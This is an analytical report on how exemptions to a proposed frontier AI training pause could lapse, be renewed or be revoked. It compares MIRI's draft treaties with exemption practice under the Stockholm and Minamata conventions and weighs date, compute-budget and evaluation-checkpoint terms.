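# Expiry, renewal and revocation of exemptions to a frontier AI training pause

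## What an exemption to a training pause is and how it can end

A training pause is a binding halt, by treaty or by law, on AI training runs above a set size or capability. An exemption is permission to carry out a particular run, or kind of run, that the pause would otherwise forbid. The holder is the developer who receives the exemption, and the reviewing authority is the body that grants, renews, suspends and revokes exemptions.

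No frontier AI training pause is in force, so rules for exemptions to one exist only in drafts. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies made new commitments, but the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) still described a slowdown as only "proposed". In the same week, Martin warned in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

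A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. The model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random. Chips adjust the weights in many small steps until the model performs well on its training data. Anyone who has the finished weights can run or copy the model. During the run, developers regularly save copies of the weights, called snapshots, and training can resume from a snapshot later, on other chips if necessary.

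The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps it takes. A common approximation is six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Pre-training is the first long run on a large body of data, and post-training covers the shorter runs that adapt the result.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, has drafted two versions of a treaty with both a training limit and an exemption clause. One accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and has its training rules in *Article IV*. The other appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher,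 Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), with a commentary on each article.

The thresholds are the same in both. The draft bans any training run above 1e24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). It caps post-training, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement, at 1e23 FLOP. Runs between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP may go ahead under monitoring. Smaller runs need no approval. It would take 16 high-end chips about a week to reach 1e22 FLOP.

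An invented case shows what these figures mean for a holder. A developer has an exemption to train a medical-research model of 200 billion weights, with a compute budget (the total FLOP allowed) of 1e25. It uses 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each rated at 990 trillion operations per second in If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*. Real runs never reach the rated speed, so assume 40% utilisation:

- 10,000 chips × 990 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 4e18 FLOP per second
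- 1e25 ÷ 4e18 = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days
- at an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, $480,000 a day and about $13.9 million for the whole run

The medical model uses ten times the training compute that the draft allows. Its cluster passes the monitoring threshold about 42 minutes after the start and the prohibited level before the end of the third day, so about 26 of the 29 days are lawful only because of the exemption. The run is large but not unusual for the industry. A footnote in MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) puts the number of models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP at about 30 as of 2025, starting with GPT-4. At two bytes each, the finished weights take up about 400 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

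Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit training by what the resulting model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before the run, so they used FLOP as a proxy. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, two years after the grant, a 1e25 FLOP exemption would allow a model that would have taken 9e25 FLOP at the outset. Their draft restricts research on better algorithms partly to slow this down, but they acknowledge in the commentary that some progress may be impossible to stop. An exemption with no end date could therefore come to permit more capable models every year without anyone amending it.

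### What the exemption clauses contain

The draft calls exemptions "carveouts". Both versions list safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples, along with other activities that the Director-General, who heads the treaty's technical agency, deems safe. A carveout can allow a run above 1e24 FLOP under the agency's oversight. It can also create a presumption of approval for runs in the monitored band.

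The versions differ on who approves carve-outs. In the book version, a carve-out needs a two-thirds vote of the treaty's Executive Council. In the November 2025 report, the council initially has two members, the United States and China, and makes its own decisions by consensus. MIRI describes the same arrangement in the 2026 summary. However, the Coalition Technical Body, the report's name for the agency, authorises carve-outs without a consensus vote, and either country can veto them.

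The two versions also have different rules for approving a monitored run. Under the book version, a run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend its review any number of times by giving notice, and a state can appeal against excessive delay. The report instead requires American and Chinese inspectors to be physically present at the facility and to approve the run in writing. Either country's inspectors can withhold approval or require changes.

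Both versions let the agency halt a run if monitoring turns up "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", until the agency considers it safe to continue. In the report, this power covers all runs above 1e22 FLOP, so it applies to the exempted medical model, which also needs the inspectors' signatures. In the book version, it covers only reported runs between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP. An exempted run of 1e25 FLOP is therefore subject only to the requirement of agency oversight, which the clause does not define.

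| | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants a carve-out | Agency, after a two-thirds council vote | Technical body, subject to a US or Chinese veto |
| Start of a monitored run | Approved after 30 days without a response | Written approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Halt on worrying results | Yes, for runs of 1e22 to 1e24 FLOP; unclear above | Yes, for all runs above 1e22 FLOP |
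| Expiry date for a carve-out | None | None |
| Renewal procedure | None | None |
| Rule for the weights afterwards | None | None |

The last three rows matter most here because they show that neither carve-out clause sets a term, provides for renewal or revocation, or covers what happens to the weights once permission has ended. The closest provision to a rule on weights is the agency's right to request copies of the model during and after a monitored run. The agency can test those copies, but the holder keeps its own.

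Scher and colleagues may simply have left this for later. They offer their text as an example and point out that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspections to separate agreements. But where they knowingly postpone a detail, they tend to add a bracketed note promising an annex, and the carve-out clause has no such note. They also put time limits on other powers. For instance, the Director-General can change the FLOP thresholds in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. A similar sentence would have given carve-outs an expiry date. The Stockholm and Minamata conventions on hazardous chemicals set expiry dates for exemptions, so they are a better guide on this point than any of the AI drafts.

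The gap on weights matters more because Article IV of the MIRI draft prohibits training a large model but not keeping or running one. The commentary accepts that existing models above the limit, between 50 and 100 of them in mid-2025, will stay in use. Under that article alone, a holder whose exemption had ended could keep the weights and continue to use them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a stricter rule, under which states would prohibit the development, possession and use of systems above 1e24 FLOP. If a treaty of that kind allowed exemptions, a holder would be in breach as soon as its exemption ended, unless the exemption also covered disposal of the weights.

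### Lapse, refusal, suspension and revocation

An exemption lapses when its term ends without renewal, and this requires no decision or finding of fault. Suppose the medical model's exemption lasts 40 days and an equipment failure stops the cluster for 15 of them. The exemption lapses after 25 days of actual training, leaving a good model unfinished at 8.6e24 FLOP, or 86% of the budget, although the holder has broken no rule.

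Refusal of renewal also takes effect when the term runs out, but here the holder has asked for more time and the reviewing authority has considered and rejected the request. The holder can dispute that decision, which presumably comes with reasons, and can keep training until the original end date. A 29-day run may finish by then, in which case the refusal affects only later training.

Suspension is a temporary order to stop while the authority establishes the facts. The holder keeps the exemption and can later resume the run from the latest snapshot. The halt order in the MIRI draft is a suspension with no maximum length. If the holder keeps paying for the chips, a 30-day suspension costs $14.4 million, slightly more than the entire run. If the exemption has a fixed term that keeps running during the suspension, a long enough suspension will cause the exemption to lapse without any finding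 against the holder.

Revocation is a final decision by the authority to end an exemption before its term is over. It needs grounds, evidence and some kind of hearing far more than a lapse does, because the authority is taking away something it has already granted, often after the holder has spent heavily relying on it.

Whether a treaty relies on revocation or expiry also determines whether the side that wants to end an exemption or the side that wants to continue it has to persuade the other. In the November 2025 report, each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, which on its plain wording includes decisions to revoke an exemption as well as decisions to grant one. Suppose the technical body wants to end an American holder's exemption. If the exemption is open-ended, a US veto keeps the run going. If it has a fixed term, the holder needs a new authorisation to continue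 past the end of that term, and a Chinese veto is enough to block it.

The two-thirds rule has much the same effect. On a council of 15, for example, a grant takes ten votes. The book version does not specify a majority for revocation, but if it were also ten, six members could keep an open-ended exemption in force indefinitely by voting against revocation. With a fixed term, those six could end it by voting against renewal. This is a strong reason to prefer fixed terms for a pause meant to hold by default, although they also let one hostile government, or a hostile minority, end an exemption that is doing no harm.

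Ending an exemption by any route does not undo the training already done. If the authority revokes the medical exemption at the end of day 20, the latest snapshot will have been trained with up to 6.9e24 FLOP, nearly seven times the draft's limit.

### The end of the pause itself

An exemption can also become unnecessary because the pause ends or because the limit rises above the size of the run. Governments make that decision separately, and it applies to everyone. The MIRI draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might lift the pause once alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) has a years-long record of success and experts agree that its methods would work on superintelligence. They would also look for strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project.

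In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined the exit terms of arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement. Finke found that these terms mostly cover a state that wants to leave early, and that none specify criteria for ending the treaty altogether. Finke uses "relaxation conditions" for conditions that raise the compute limit, and "termination conditions" for the subset that end the agreement permanently.

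Finke recommends a fixed period of five years. During that time a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties cannot agree on those conditions by the end of the five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could withdraw on four months' notice, so that signatories could respond to an outsider catching up. Four months is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice.

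Finke acknowledges that a time limit alone is easy to verify but a poor indicator of whether the danger has passed, and that developers who expect no extension can spend the last months of the pause preparing to scale up. The same objection applies to an exemption's term, but less is at stake because a reviewing authority that gets one date wrong has misjudged only one training run.

The two kinds of ending interact. In the November 2025 report, supervised AI activities are open only to parties to the agreement, and a withdrawing state has to give up or disable its large chip clusters. A holder in that state would therefore lose its exemption in practice, however well it had behaved. Relaxing the pause would help the holder. If governments later raised the limit to 2e25 FLOP, the medical run would need no exemption, and a developer whose exemption had ended on day 20 could load the last snapshot,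 if it still existed, and finish the remaining nine days of training.

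## How exemptions expire under the Stockholm and Minamata conventions

The Stockholm Convention, which has 186 parties, bans or restricts persistent organic pollutants, chemicals that break down slowly, travel long distances and harm people and wildlife. The Minamata Convention, which has 153 parties, phases out products and industrial processes that use mercury. Both treaties let a member state continue some banned uses for a few years, with an end date fixed in advance and a procedure for renewal. The MIRI drafts lack both. Since 2025 there has also been a record of how governments respond when an exemption holder asks for more time.

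The reviewing authority in each treaty is its Conference of the Parties, where the member states meet, usually every two years, to make decisions under the treaty. A permanent secretariat handles the paperwork between meetings.

### The Stockholm register

When the conference of the parties to the Stockholm Convention adds a chemical to Annex A (elimination) or Annex B (restriction), it also decides which uses may continue by exemption. An expert body, the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee, advises it on which uses still lack an alternative. A state registers for an exemption by writing to the secretariat and needs no approval.

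Article 4 of the Stockholm Convention sets the rules for specific exemptions, and the secretariat reproduces it in the *Revised review process for entries in the Register of Specific Exemptions*. The public register shows which states hold which exemptions and when each one expires. By default, all registrations for a chemical expire together, five years after the ban on that chemical takes effect, so a state that joins the treaty and registers in the fourth year has an exemption for about one year. A state can choose an earlier expiry date, and it can withdraw its exemption at any time by written notice.

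The conference can extend a state's exemption by up to five years at the state's request. The state must justify its continuing need for the exemption, and the conference must take account of the special circumstances of developing countries and economies in transition. Article 4 does not limit the number of extensions.

Once no state is registered for a type of exemption, no state can register for it again. Suppose a training pause had the same rule and three countries held exemptions for medical models. If all three let their exemptions lapse, a fourth country that later needed one could not register for it. The category would stay open as long as one of the three kept its registration.

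The extension procedure works backwards from the last conference before the expiry date:

1. At least 12 months before the meeting, the state sends the secretariat a report justifying its request.
2. At least 11 months before, the secretariat circulates the report and asks parties and observers for any other relevant information.
3. Replies are due at least 6 months before.
4. At least 5 months before, the secretariat compiles the material, translates it where necessary and sends it to all parties.
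5. At least 3 months before, the secretariat circulates its own review of the evidence, including the availability of alternatives and the options for controlling emissions.
6. The conference decides at the meeting, while the exemption is still in force.

With two years between meetings, a request can fall due as much as three years before the exemption expires.

Five years is only the default term, and the parties can agree to a longer one. In 2025 they banned medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, which manufacturers use mainly to make plastics flexible, but let some uses in ammunition and in defence and space equipment continue until as late as 2041. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025), the European Union had planned to ask for that date, with a possible extension until the equipment wears out. A government that expects trouble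 renewing an exemption has good reason to bargain for a long term at the outset, when the other parties want its agreement to the ban.

### South Korea's firefighting foam

South Korea is the only party ever to request a Stockholm extension, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Requests for extension of an exemption in the Register*. Its exemptions covered firefighting foams containing PFOA and PFOS, two long-lasting fluorinated chemicals, in installed systems for liquid-fuel fires. The PFOA exemption was due to expire on 2 June 2026. The last conference before that date opened on 28 April 2025, so Korea had to apply about 25 months before the exemption expired.

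The secretariat met its deadlines. According to the Stockholm Convention's page on the Korean requests, it circulated them on 8 May 2024 and its own review on 24 January 2025, four days before the deadline. Guatemala, Nigeria, Myanmar, the European Union and Peru sent information. But Korea then revised its requests, and the other parties received the new version on 10 December, about six weeks after the deadline for replies. More information from Korea followed on 27 December. All five replies therefore came before the version of the request that the conference decided on.

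At the meeting, many delegates had reservations about continued use of PFOA and the precedent an extension would set. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025), from an independent service that covers environmental negotiations, records suggestions to narrow the exemption, shorten it, and limit it to Korea. On 2 May 2025 the conference adopted decision SC-12/1, which extended both exemptions by four years, to 2 June 2030. Korea had originally asked for an extension to 2031.

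This was an easy case because Korea had already banned the manufacture, import and sale of these chemicals for firefighting foam. It wanted more time to run down its existing stocks, a much smaller request than permission to keep producing. The Council of the European Union backed the request because Korea still had stocks to dispose of and might need them for a large fire at an airport or petrochemical plant if the alternatives did not work well enough. The convention has a separate rule on leftover stocks.

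### The Minamata limits

The Minamata Convention (2013) gives each listed mercury product and process a phase-out date. Under Article 6, a state can register for an exemption from that date when it joins the treaty. If the conference of the parties later adds a product or process to the list, a state can register until the change takes effect for that state. The state must explain why it needs the exemption, but nobody has to approve the registration. The exemption expires five years after the phase-out date unless the state chose a shorter period.

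The conference can then extend the exemption, taking account of three things:

- a report from the state that justifies the extension and describes what it has done, and plans to do, to end the need for it
- the available information, including on products and processes that use less mercury or none
- what is being done to store mercury and dispose of mercury waste safely

The conference can extend an exemption only once for each product and phase-out date. The extension lasts five years unless the state asks for less. As Article 6 is worded, the conference can therefore refuse a request but cannot shorten the extension.

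Article 6 also bars any party from having an exemption in effect more than ten years after the phase-out date. For products with a 2020 phase-out date, exemptions expired at the end of 2025, and no extension can run past 2030. The conference cannot waive this limit by an ordinary decision.

| | Stockholm, Article 4 | Minamata, Article 6 |
|---|---|---|
| First term | Five years from the date the ban takes effect | Five years from the phase-out date |
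| Approval of the first term | None; the state registers | None; the state registers and explains its need |
| Length of an extension | Up to five years | Five years, or less if the state asks for less |
| Number of extensions | No stated limit | One |
| Absolute end | None | Ten years after the phase-out date |
| Latest date for a request | 12 months before the deciding meeting | Two months before the deciding meeting |

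Under both treaties, a party can hold an exemption for the first five years without anyone's agreement, but it needs a decision of the full Conference of the Parties to extend it. The MIRI drafts instead require approval at the start.

Under Article 5 of the Minamata Convention, a factory that did not exist when the treaty took effect for its country may not use the listed mercury processes, even with an exemption. The exemptions for industrial processes are meant to give existing plants time to convert or close.

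### The first Minamata extensions

Bangladesh, India and Thailand made the first requests for extensions under Minamata, at the conference in Geneva in November 2025. Each wanted five more years for mercury products with a 2020 phase-out date. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 4 November 2025* (2025) gives their reasons. Bangladesh requested extensions for seven product categories because it lacked current market data or affordable alternatives. Thailand and India each requested extensions for six. Thailand wanted time to build its capacity to replace the products, and India said that the phase-out would take longer in rural and remote regions.

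Several delegates doubted that the requests met the criteria in Article 6. The African Group wanted the conference to refer all three countries to the Implementation and Compliance Committee, which deals with parties struggling to meet their obligations. Switzerland and Uruguay supported this, but the United States wanted the conference to decide the requests itself. IPEN, a network of environmental groups, argued in its *Interventions* that countries had had more than enough time to prepare, and that some of those asking for exemptions had received international funding to phase mercury out. During the debate, IPEN added that earlier conferences had already confirmed that alternatives existed.

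The president sent the three countries to consult with the others. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that Bangladesh submitted a revised request during the meeting and India promised one. On the final day the conference granted all three extensions without further discussion.

However, Bangladesh and India received narrower terms than they had first requested. According to the exemptions register of the Minamata Convention, Bangladesh received four product groups instead of seven, and it may import them but not manufacture or export them. Its permission ends in 2027 for high-pressure mercury lamps, in 2028 for switches and relays, and in 2030 for batteries and for a group covering pesticides, biocides and antiseptics. India received four categories instead of six, all until 2030. Thailand, which did not revise its request, received all six of its categories until 2030. So although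 the conference could not shorten an extension, the other parties could persuade a state to ask for less.

The Minamata Convention's *Decision MC-6/7* (2025) grants all three requests and welcomes the extra information in two of them, but contains no finding on alternatives or on any country's plans to end its need for the exemption. The decision therefore does not show whether the three countries met the test. If the conference ever refuses a request, that state could fairly ask what these three had shown that it had not.

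The decision also rules out any new registrations for the 2020 phase-out dates after 31 December 2025, citing paragraph 8 of Article 6. But that paragraph makes an exception for states that join the treaty, which can register for a product until the ten-year limit while any party still holds an extended exemption for it. On that wording, a new member could still register for mercury switches and relays until 2030, since all three countries hold extensions for some of them. A drafter who wants a category to close should avoid such an exception, or at least make sure that later decisions apply it.

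The African Group had also asked for a clear procedure, and the conference adopted one at the same meeting. Under the Minamata Convention's *Decision MC-6/6* (2025), a state must apply at least two months, and preferably six, before the last conference ahead of the expiry date. It is expected to provide the Article 6 information for each product or process. The secretariat may consult the state, but the timetable has no comment period and no secretariat review like Stockholm's. The 153 governments could therefore have as little as two months to check a claim that no affordable substitute exists.

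### How many holders asked for more time

Across both treaties, the parties have decided extension requests from four countries and granted all of them. This suggests that an expiry date is weak protection against a holder that wants to continue, since any such holder can apparently do so. Most holders of mercury exemptions, however, never asked for an extension. Thirteen parties are on the Minamata Convention's register for products with a 2020 phase-out date. Three obtained extensions, and the other ten (Argentina, Botswana, Canada, China, Eswatini, Ghana, Iran, Lesotho, Madagascar and Peru) let their exemptions lapse at the end of 2025. Ghana and India also held exemptions for making acetaldehyde, an industrial chemical, with mercury, and those expired in 2023 without an extension.

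Even the three countries that asked for extensions gave up part of their exemptions. India's original exemption covered every listed product, and Thailand did not keep its exemption for antiseptics. The parts they gave up ended on the expiry date without a dispute.

Some of the lapses probably had very little effect on the holder. Registering took only a letter and an explanation, so a cautious government could register for everything on the list, as Botswana and Madagascar did for imports. Other lapses affected production. China's exemption was for manufacturing mercury thermometers and blood-pressure gauges, and Canada's included the manufacture of certain fluorescent lamps.

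A lapsed register entry does not prove that the mercury use stopped. Mexico has no registered exemption for chlor-alkali production, a way of making chlorine that can involve mercury, and was due to end mercury use there in 2025. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), the compliance committee welcomed Mexico's plan for doing so and recommended that it carry the plan out by 2028. This in effect gave Mexico three more years, although it held no exemption. If a training pause treated late compliance the same way, the expiry date would matter less than how long the compliance body was willing to tolerate delay.

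The four successful requests are probably a better guide to an AI pause than the ten lapses. A government with a mercury exemption has five years to switch to a substitute, and if it does, it loses nothing when the exemption ends. The developer of the medical model has no substitute. If its exemption expires during the training run, it will have spent millions of dollars on a partly trained model that it could finish with a little more time. Almost every developer in that position would ask for a renewal. If reviewing authorities behaved as the two conferences have so far, almost all of these developers would get one, perhaps on narrower terms.

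Four requests are a small sample, and all four were modest. Still, it is striking that none was refused, because refusing would have been easy. The Minamata parties have never agreed on whether they may vote on matters of substance, so the president sought consensus on the three requests. A single determined objector could probably have blocked them, and the exemptions would have lapsed eight weeks later. Instead, the opponents gave their consent in return for smaller exemptions and a timetable for future requests.

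Minamata's absolute limit is more valuable than its review because it works even if the conference never refuses an extension. The limit's first real test will come in 2030, when the extended product exemptions of Bangladesh, India and Thailand run out for good. Five countries, including the United States, also have chlor-alkali exemptions that expire in 2030, but they can still ask for another five years.

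### The reopening of the UV-328 ban

The parties to a convention can change an expiry date or reopen a closed list if they agree to. In 2025 the Stockholm parties reopened a ban for the first time, to add an exemption for aircraft. They had banned the chemical, UV-328, which protects plastics and coatings from sunlight, in 2023, with exemptions for only some uses, such as vehicle parts.

During the expert review of UV-328, the airline industry assured the committee that it was already switching to alternatives. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the industry association was wrong. After the ban, UV-328 turned up in sealing tapes and adhesives on nearly 4,000 aircraft destined for more than 60 countries. Each aircraft contained eight or nine grams, for a total of about 36 kilograms. Ethiopia proposed a five-year exemption.

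*BRS Conventions COPs Highlights* (Allan, Dubrova and colleagues, 2025) reports that a state bound by the UV-328 ban could not accept delivery of new aircraft without breaking it. Thirty-six countries had avoided this problem by opting out of the ban, which left them free to use the chemical for anything. Supporters of the exemption argued that a small, temporary permission for aircraft would do less damage than these opt-outs. They also pointed out that the industry was already replacing the material, and some thought the exemption would not lead to any new production of UV-328. The European Commission said on EU Monitor that nobody had known about the need for the exemption in 2023. The EU supported the exemption provided it was as short as possible and lasted no more than five years.

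Opponents worried more about the precedent than about the nine grams. IPEN (2025) urged the parties not to reopen the decision and called the precedent dangerous. Giulia Carlini, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, argued in an interview with Krishnamurthy (2025), in *New proposal to add exemptions for a banned hazardous chemical*, that a new exemption would invite requests to reopen other decisions. She said UV-328 had been through both the scientific review and the political decision, and countries had begun to carry out the ban. She also saw the airlines' economic interests behind Ethiopia's proposal.

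Delegates also objected that a company has less reason to give the expert committee accurate information before a ban if it can obtain an exemption afterward, and that a company that has already paid for a substitute loses out to a competitor that waited. Allan and colleagues describe the same worry about chlorpyrifos, a pesticide that the parties banned at the same meeting. Delegates kept adding exemptions that the committee had not recommended, and one committee member felt this devalued its work.

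Before amending the ban on 9 May 2025, the parties considered other options. They could have asked the expert committee for an assessment first, relied on an existing provision for articles already in use, or reassured the affected countries that nobody would treat them as being in breach. The new exemption covers use but not production and expires no later than the end of 2030, according to the treaty notice from the United Nations (2025). The conference asked states using the exemption to report each year, as far as feasible, on quantities and their progress in phasing out the chemical. It asked the expert committee to assess these reports for the next conference. In a companion decision, it strongly urged parties not to use the amendment procedure for new exemptions again.

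The exemption also grew during the negotiations. Ethiopia had asked for it to cover tape and adhesives, and the final version added polyurethane coatings. In a statement after the decision, IPEN objected that the parties had added the coatings behind closed doors with no documented evidence, and said the change could increase the use of UV-328 to 200 times what the industry had originally requested. If that estimate is roughly right, the argument about a few grams per aircraft supports only part of the exemption.

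On the original request, the supporters had the better case, because keeping 36 kilograms inside the ban was not worth leaving 36 countries outside it. But the opponents were right about the incentives, and the outcome did little to fix them. The industry got its exemption despite giving the committee a wrong assurance, and the plea not to repeat the exercise is not binding.

A training pause would run into late requests of the same kind. Before the pause, a developer might tell the reviewing authority that it could train its medical model with less than 1e24 FLOP, and then find that it needed ten times as much. If there were no lawful way to consider such a case, governments would be under pressure to renegotiate the treaty or leave it. But the main argument for the aircraft exemption was that the quantities were tiny, and that argument would not apply to training runs. One exempted run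 can produce a model that anyone with the weights can copy thousands of times, so the number of exemptions is a poor measure of the risk. A late request should therefore have to pass at least the same expert review as an early one, which the UV-328 request did not.

### Limits of the comparison

Under both conventions, states hold the exemptions. A company that wants to use an exempted chemical depends on its government to register and, later, to ask for more time. Companies could not approach the conference themselves, so South Africa's environment authorities, for instance, published a notice telling industry which Stockholm exemptions were open for application, including the one for UV-328.

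If a pause worked this way, the medical developer's government would hold the exemption and could share it among several developers. It could also let the exemption lapse for reasons unrelated to the developer, such as a change of minister or a missed deadline. The treaty would set the outer limits, and national law would have to specify which company could train which model and what that company could do if its government failed to apply in time.

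The conventions' procedures also take much longer than a training run. The Stockholm calendar starts a year before the meeting that decides the request, which is long enough for the medical developer to complete its 29-day run twelve times. Even Minamata's two months is about twice the length of the run. A conference that meets every two years could set the general rules for exemptions and the date on which a whole category closes, but a much faster body would have to handle individual runs.

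The conventions also manage the phase-out of existing uses. Airlines already had the aircraft, or had ordered them, and Korea already had the foam, so a government can set an exemption's term by estimating how long a replacement will take. An exempted training run creates something new, and the need for the exemption may grow if the first model turns out well. Minamata's drafters treated new activity more strictly and refused to exempt new factories, and most AI exemptions would cover new activity.

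Minamata's Article 4 prohibits the manufacture, import and export of listed products after the phase-out date, but not their use, so a hospital can keep using a mercury thermometer it already owns. The MIRI draft similarly does not prohibit the use of models that are already trained. Allowing continued use does limited harm with thermometers, because they break and nobody may make new ones, but model weights do not wear out and can be copied at almost no cost.

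The largest difference is that the articles of both treaties give the conference no power to revoke an exemption before its term ends. The Stockholm Convention's *Expiration and Withdrawal* lists two ways for an exemption to end, expiry and withdrawal by the state that holds it, and Minamata has the same two. In both treaties the conference can refuse to extend an exemption. Under Stockholm's Article 4 it can also review a registration and make recommendations to the state, which the state is free to ignore. The parties could presumably amend the annex to remove an exemption for everyone, but that would require a new negotiation, and the UV-328 case shows how many countries may opt out of a change they dislike.

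For most chemicals this is tolerable, because a few more years of a known use adds a roughly predictable amount of pollution. But a training run can become more dangerous as it proceeds. If tests on day 12 showed that the medical model could help design a pathogen, a reviewing authority with only the powers of these two conferences would have to allow the remaining 17 days of training, unless the developer's own government withdrew the exemption.

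## Setting the term by date, compute budget or evaluation checkpoint

Exemptions under the Stockholm and Minamata conventions end on a set date. A training exemption could instead end when the holder has used up a compute budget or reaches an evaluation checkpoint, a scheduled point at which the run may continue only if the model passes set tests. Each method leaves something unlimited, and a holder that wants more than it was granted will try to exploit that first.

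| | What it counts | Who can check it | What it fails to limit | How a holder could stretch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Days | Anyone who can tell whether training is still going on | The amount of training | Add chips, or use faster arithmetic |
| Compute budget | Arithmetic operations | Inspectors with access to the code, logs and chips | When the training happens, and with what methods | Park the run, or move work outside the count |
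| Evaluation checkpoint | Test results | Evaluators with access to a snapshot | Abilities that nobody tests for | Make the model look weaker than it is |

### A fixed date

A date is the easiest limit to check, but the authority still has to know whether training has stopped. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, the size of the medical model's cluster. But the owner can use the same chips to run existing models, which the draft allows, so inspectors also need to check what the chips are being used for.

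An expiry date alone does not limit the amount of training. Suppose the medical exemption lasts 90 days and has no compute budget. At 4e18 FLOP per second, the cluster could do about 3.1e25 FLOP, three times what the developer asked for. Doubling the cluster to 20,000 chips would raise that to 6.2e25. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, believes developers can add chips mid-run with some engineering effort. Its *Data Insights* also shows that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

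Capping the number of chips would help because it would set a firm ceiling on compute. Ten thousand H100s running at full rated speed for 90 days could do at most 7.7e25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, though that is nearly eight times the 1e25 that the developer needs.

A long term would hardly constrain a training run. Epoch AI estimates from data on 38 frontier language models that training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also estimates an economic limit on run length, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms and may do better with a shorter run. Its central estimate of that limit is 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2, and it expects frontier runs to reach it around May 2027. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* disputes the model behind this limit and finds two of its assumptions false, although past run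 lengths are consistent with all but the shortest limits the model produces. If the estimate is even roughly right, a one-year term would outlast almost any run a developer wanted to start. In 8.6 months, the medical cluster could do about 9e25 FLOP.

### A compute budget

A compute budget limits the total amount of training computation. If the developer doubles the cluster, a run with a 1e25 FLOP budget finishes in 15 days instead of 29. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute suits regulation because regulators can quantify it, measure it early and have outsiders verify it. They also call it an imperfect proxy for risk, and would use it to pick out models for closer scrutiny rather than as the sole basis for choosing safeguards.

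The total compute of a training run is usually estimated from either the model or the hardware. The first method counts six operations per weight for each token, so 1e25 FLOP is enough to train a model with 200 billion weights on about 8.3 trillion tokens. The second multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time, but it gives only a loose check. An inspector who knows that 10,000 H100s ran for 29 days can conclude only that they performed at most 2.5e25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. To enforce a limit of 1e25, the inspector also needs to know what fraction of their peak speed the chips averaged.

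The November 2025 MIRI report would require the state to submit an estimate of total FLOP, and to give the agency's staff supervised access to the training code and data, before a run above the monitored threshold begins. Keep the Future Human, a proposal for global limits on AI computation, describes two technical methods. With "attested training", the training process produces cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of compute that went into a model. With metering, the chips can do only a set amount of training before they need new permission. If the medical budget were released 1e24 FLOP at a time, the developer would need new permission about every 70 hours. These methods depend partly on secure chips that do not exist yet. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought chips that could resist a competent state were two to five years away.

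### How to count an operation

Chips do arithmetic faster on numbers with fewer bits. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic.

If a treaty converted everything into 16-bit equivalents, a holder could halve its count by switching to 8-bit numbers. Both versions of the MIRI draft, including the one on If Anyone Builds It, prevent this. They count either the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations in whatever format the developer used, and take the higher figure. The definition does not spell out the conversion, but the draft's formula for chip performance treats an operation as proportional to the length of the numbers. On that basis, 1e25 operations would count as follows:

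| Number format | 16-bit equivalent | Total operations | FLOP counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 5e24 | 1e25 | 1e25 |
| 16-bit | 1e25 | 1e25 | 1e25 |
| 32-bit | 2e25 | 1e25 | 2e25 |

Switching to 8-bit numbers therefore shortens the run, but the run still uses just as much of the compute budget. At the same utilisation, the medical run would take about 15 days, and a 90-day exemption with no compute budget would allow 6.2e25 FLOP on the original 10,000 chips.

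The draft is also ambiguous about whether repeated calculations count toward the compute budget. Developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later, which can raise the total from six operations per weight and token to about eight. The draft counts the operations "done", which presumably includes the repeated ones. If so, the medical developer could train on only 6.3 trillion tokens instead of 8.3 trillion. The exemption should state before the run begins whether repeated operations count.

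### What belongs in the count

Equipment failures raise the question of whether lost work counts against the compute budget. If the medical developer saves one snapshot a day, a crash can waste up to 3.4e23 FLOP, or 3.4% of the budget.

The authority could spare the holder this loss by counting only the training that led to the final weights. But then the holder could take the day-20 snapshot, train three versions of it for nine days each, and keep the best. Only 29 days of training would count, although the cluster had done 47 days' worth, about 1.6e25 FLOP. It would be safer to count all training and add perhaps 5% or 10% to the budget for failures.

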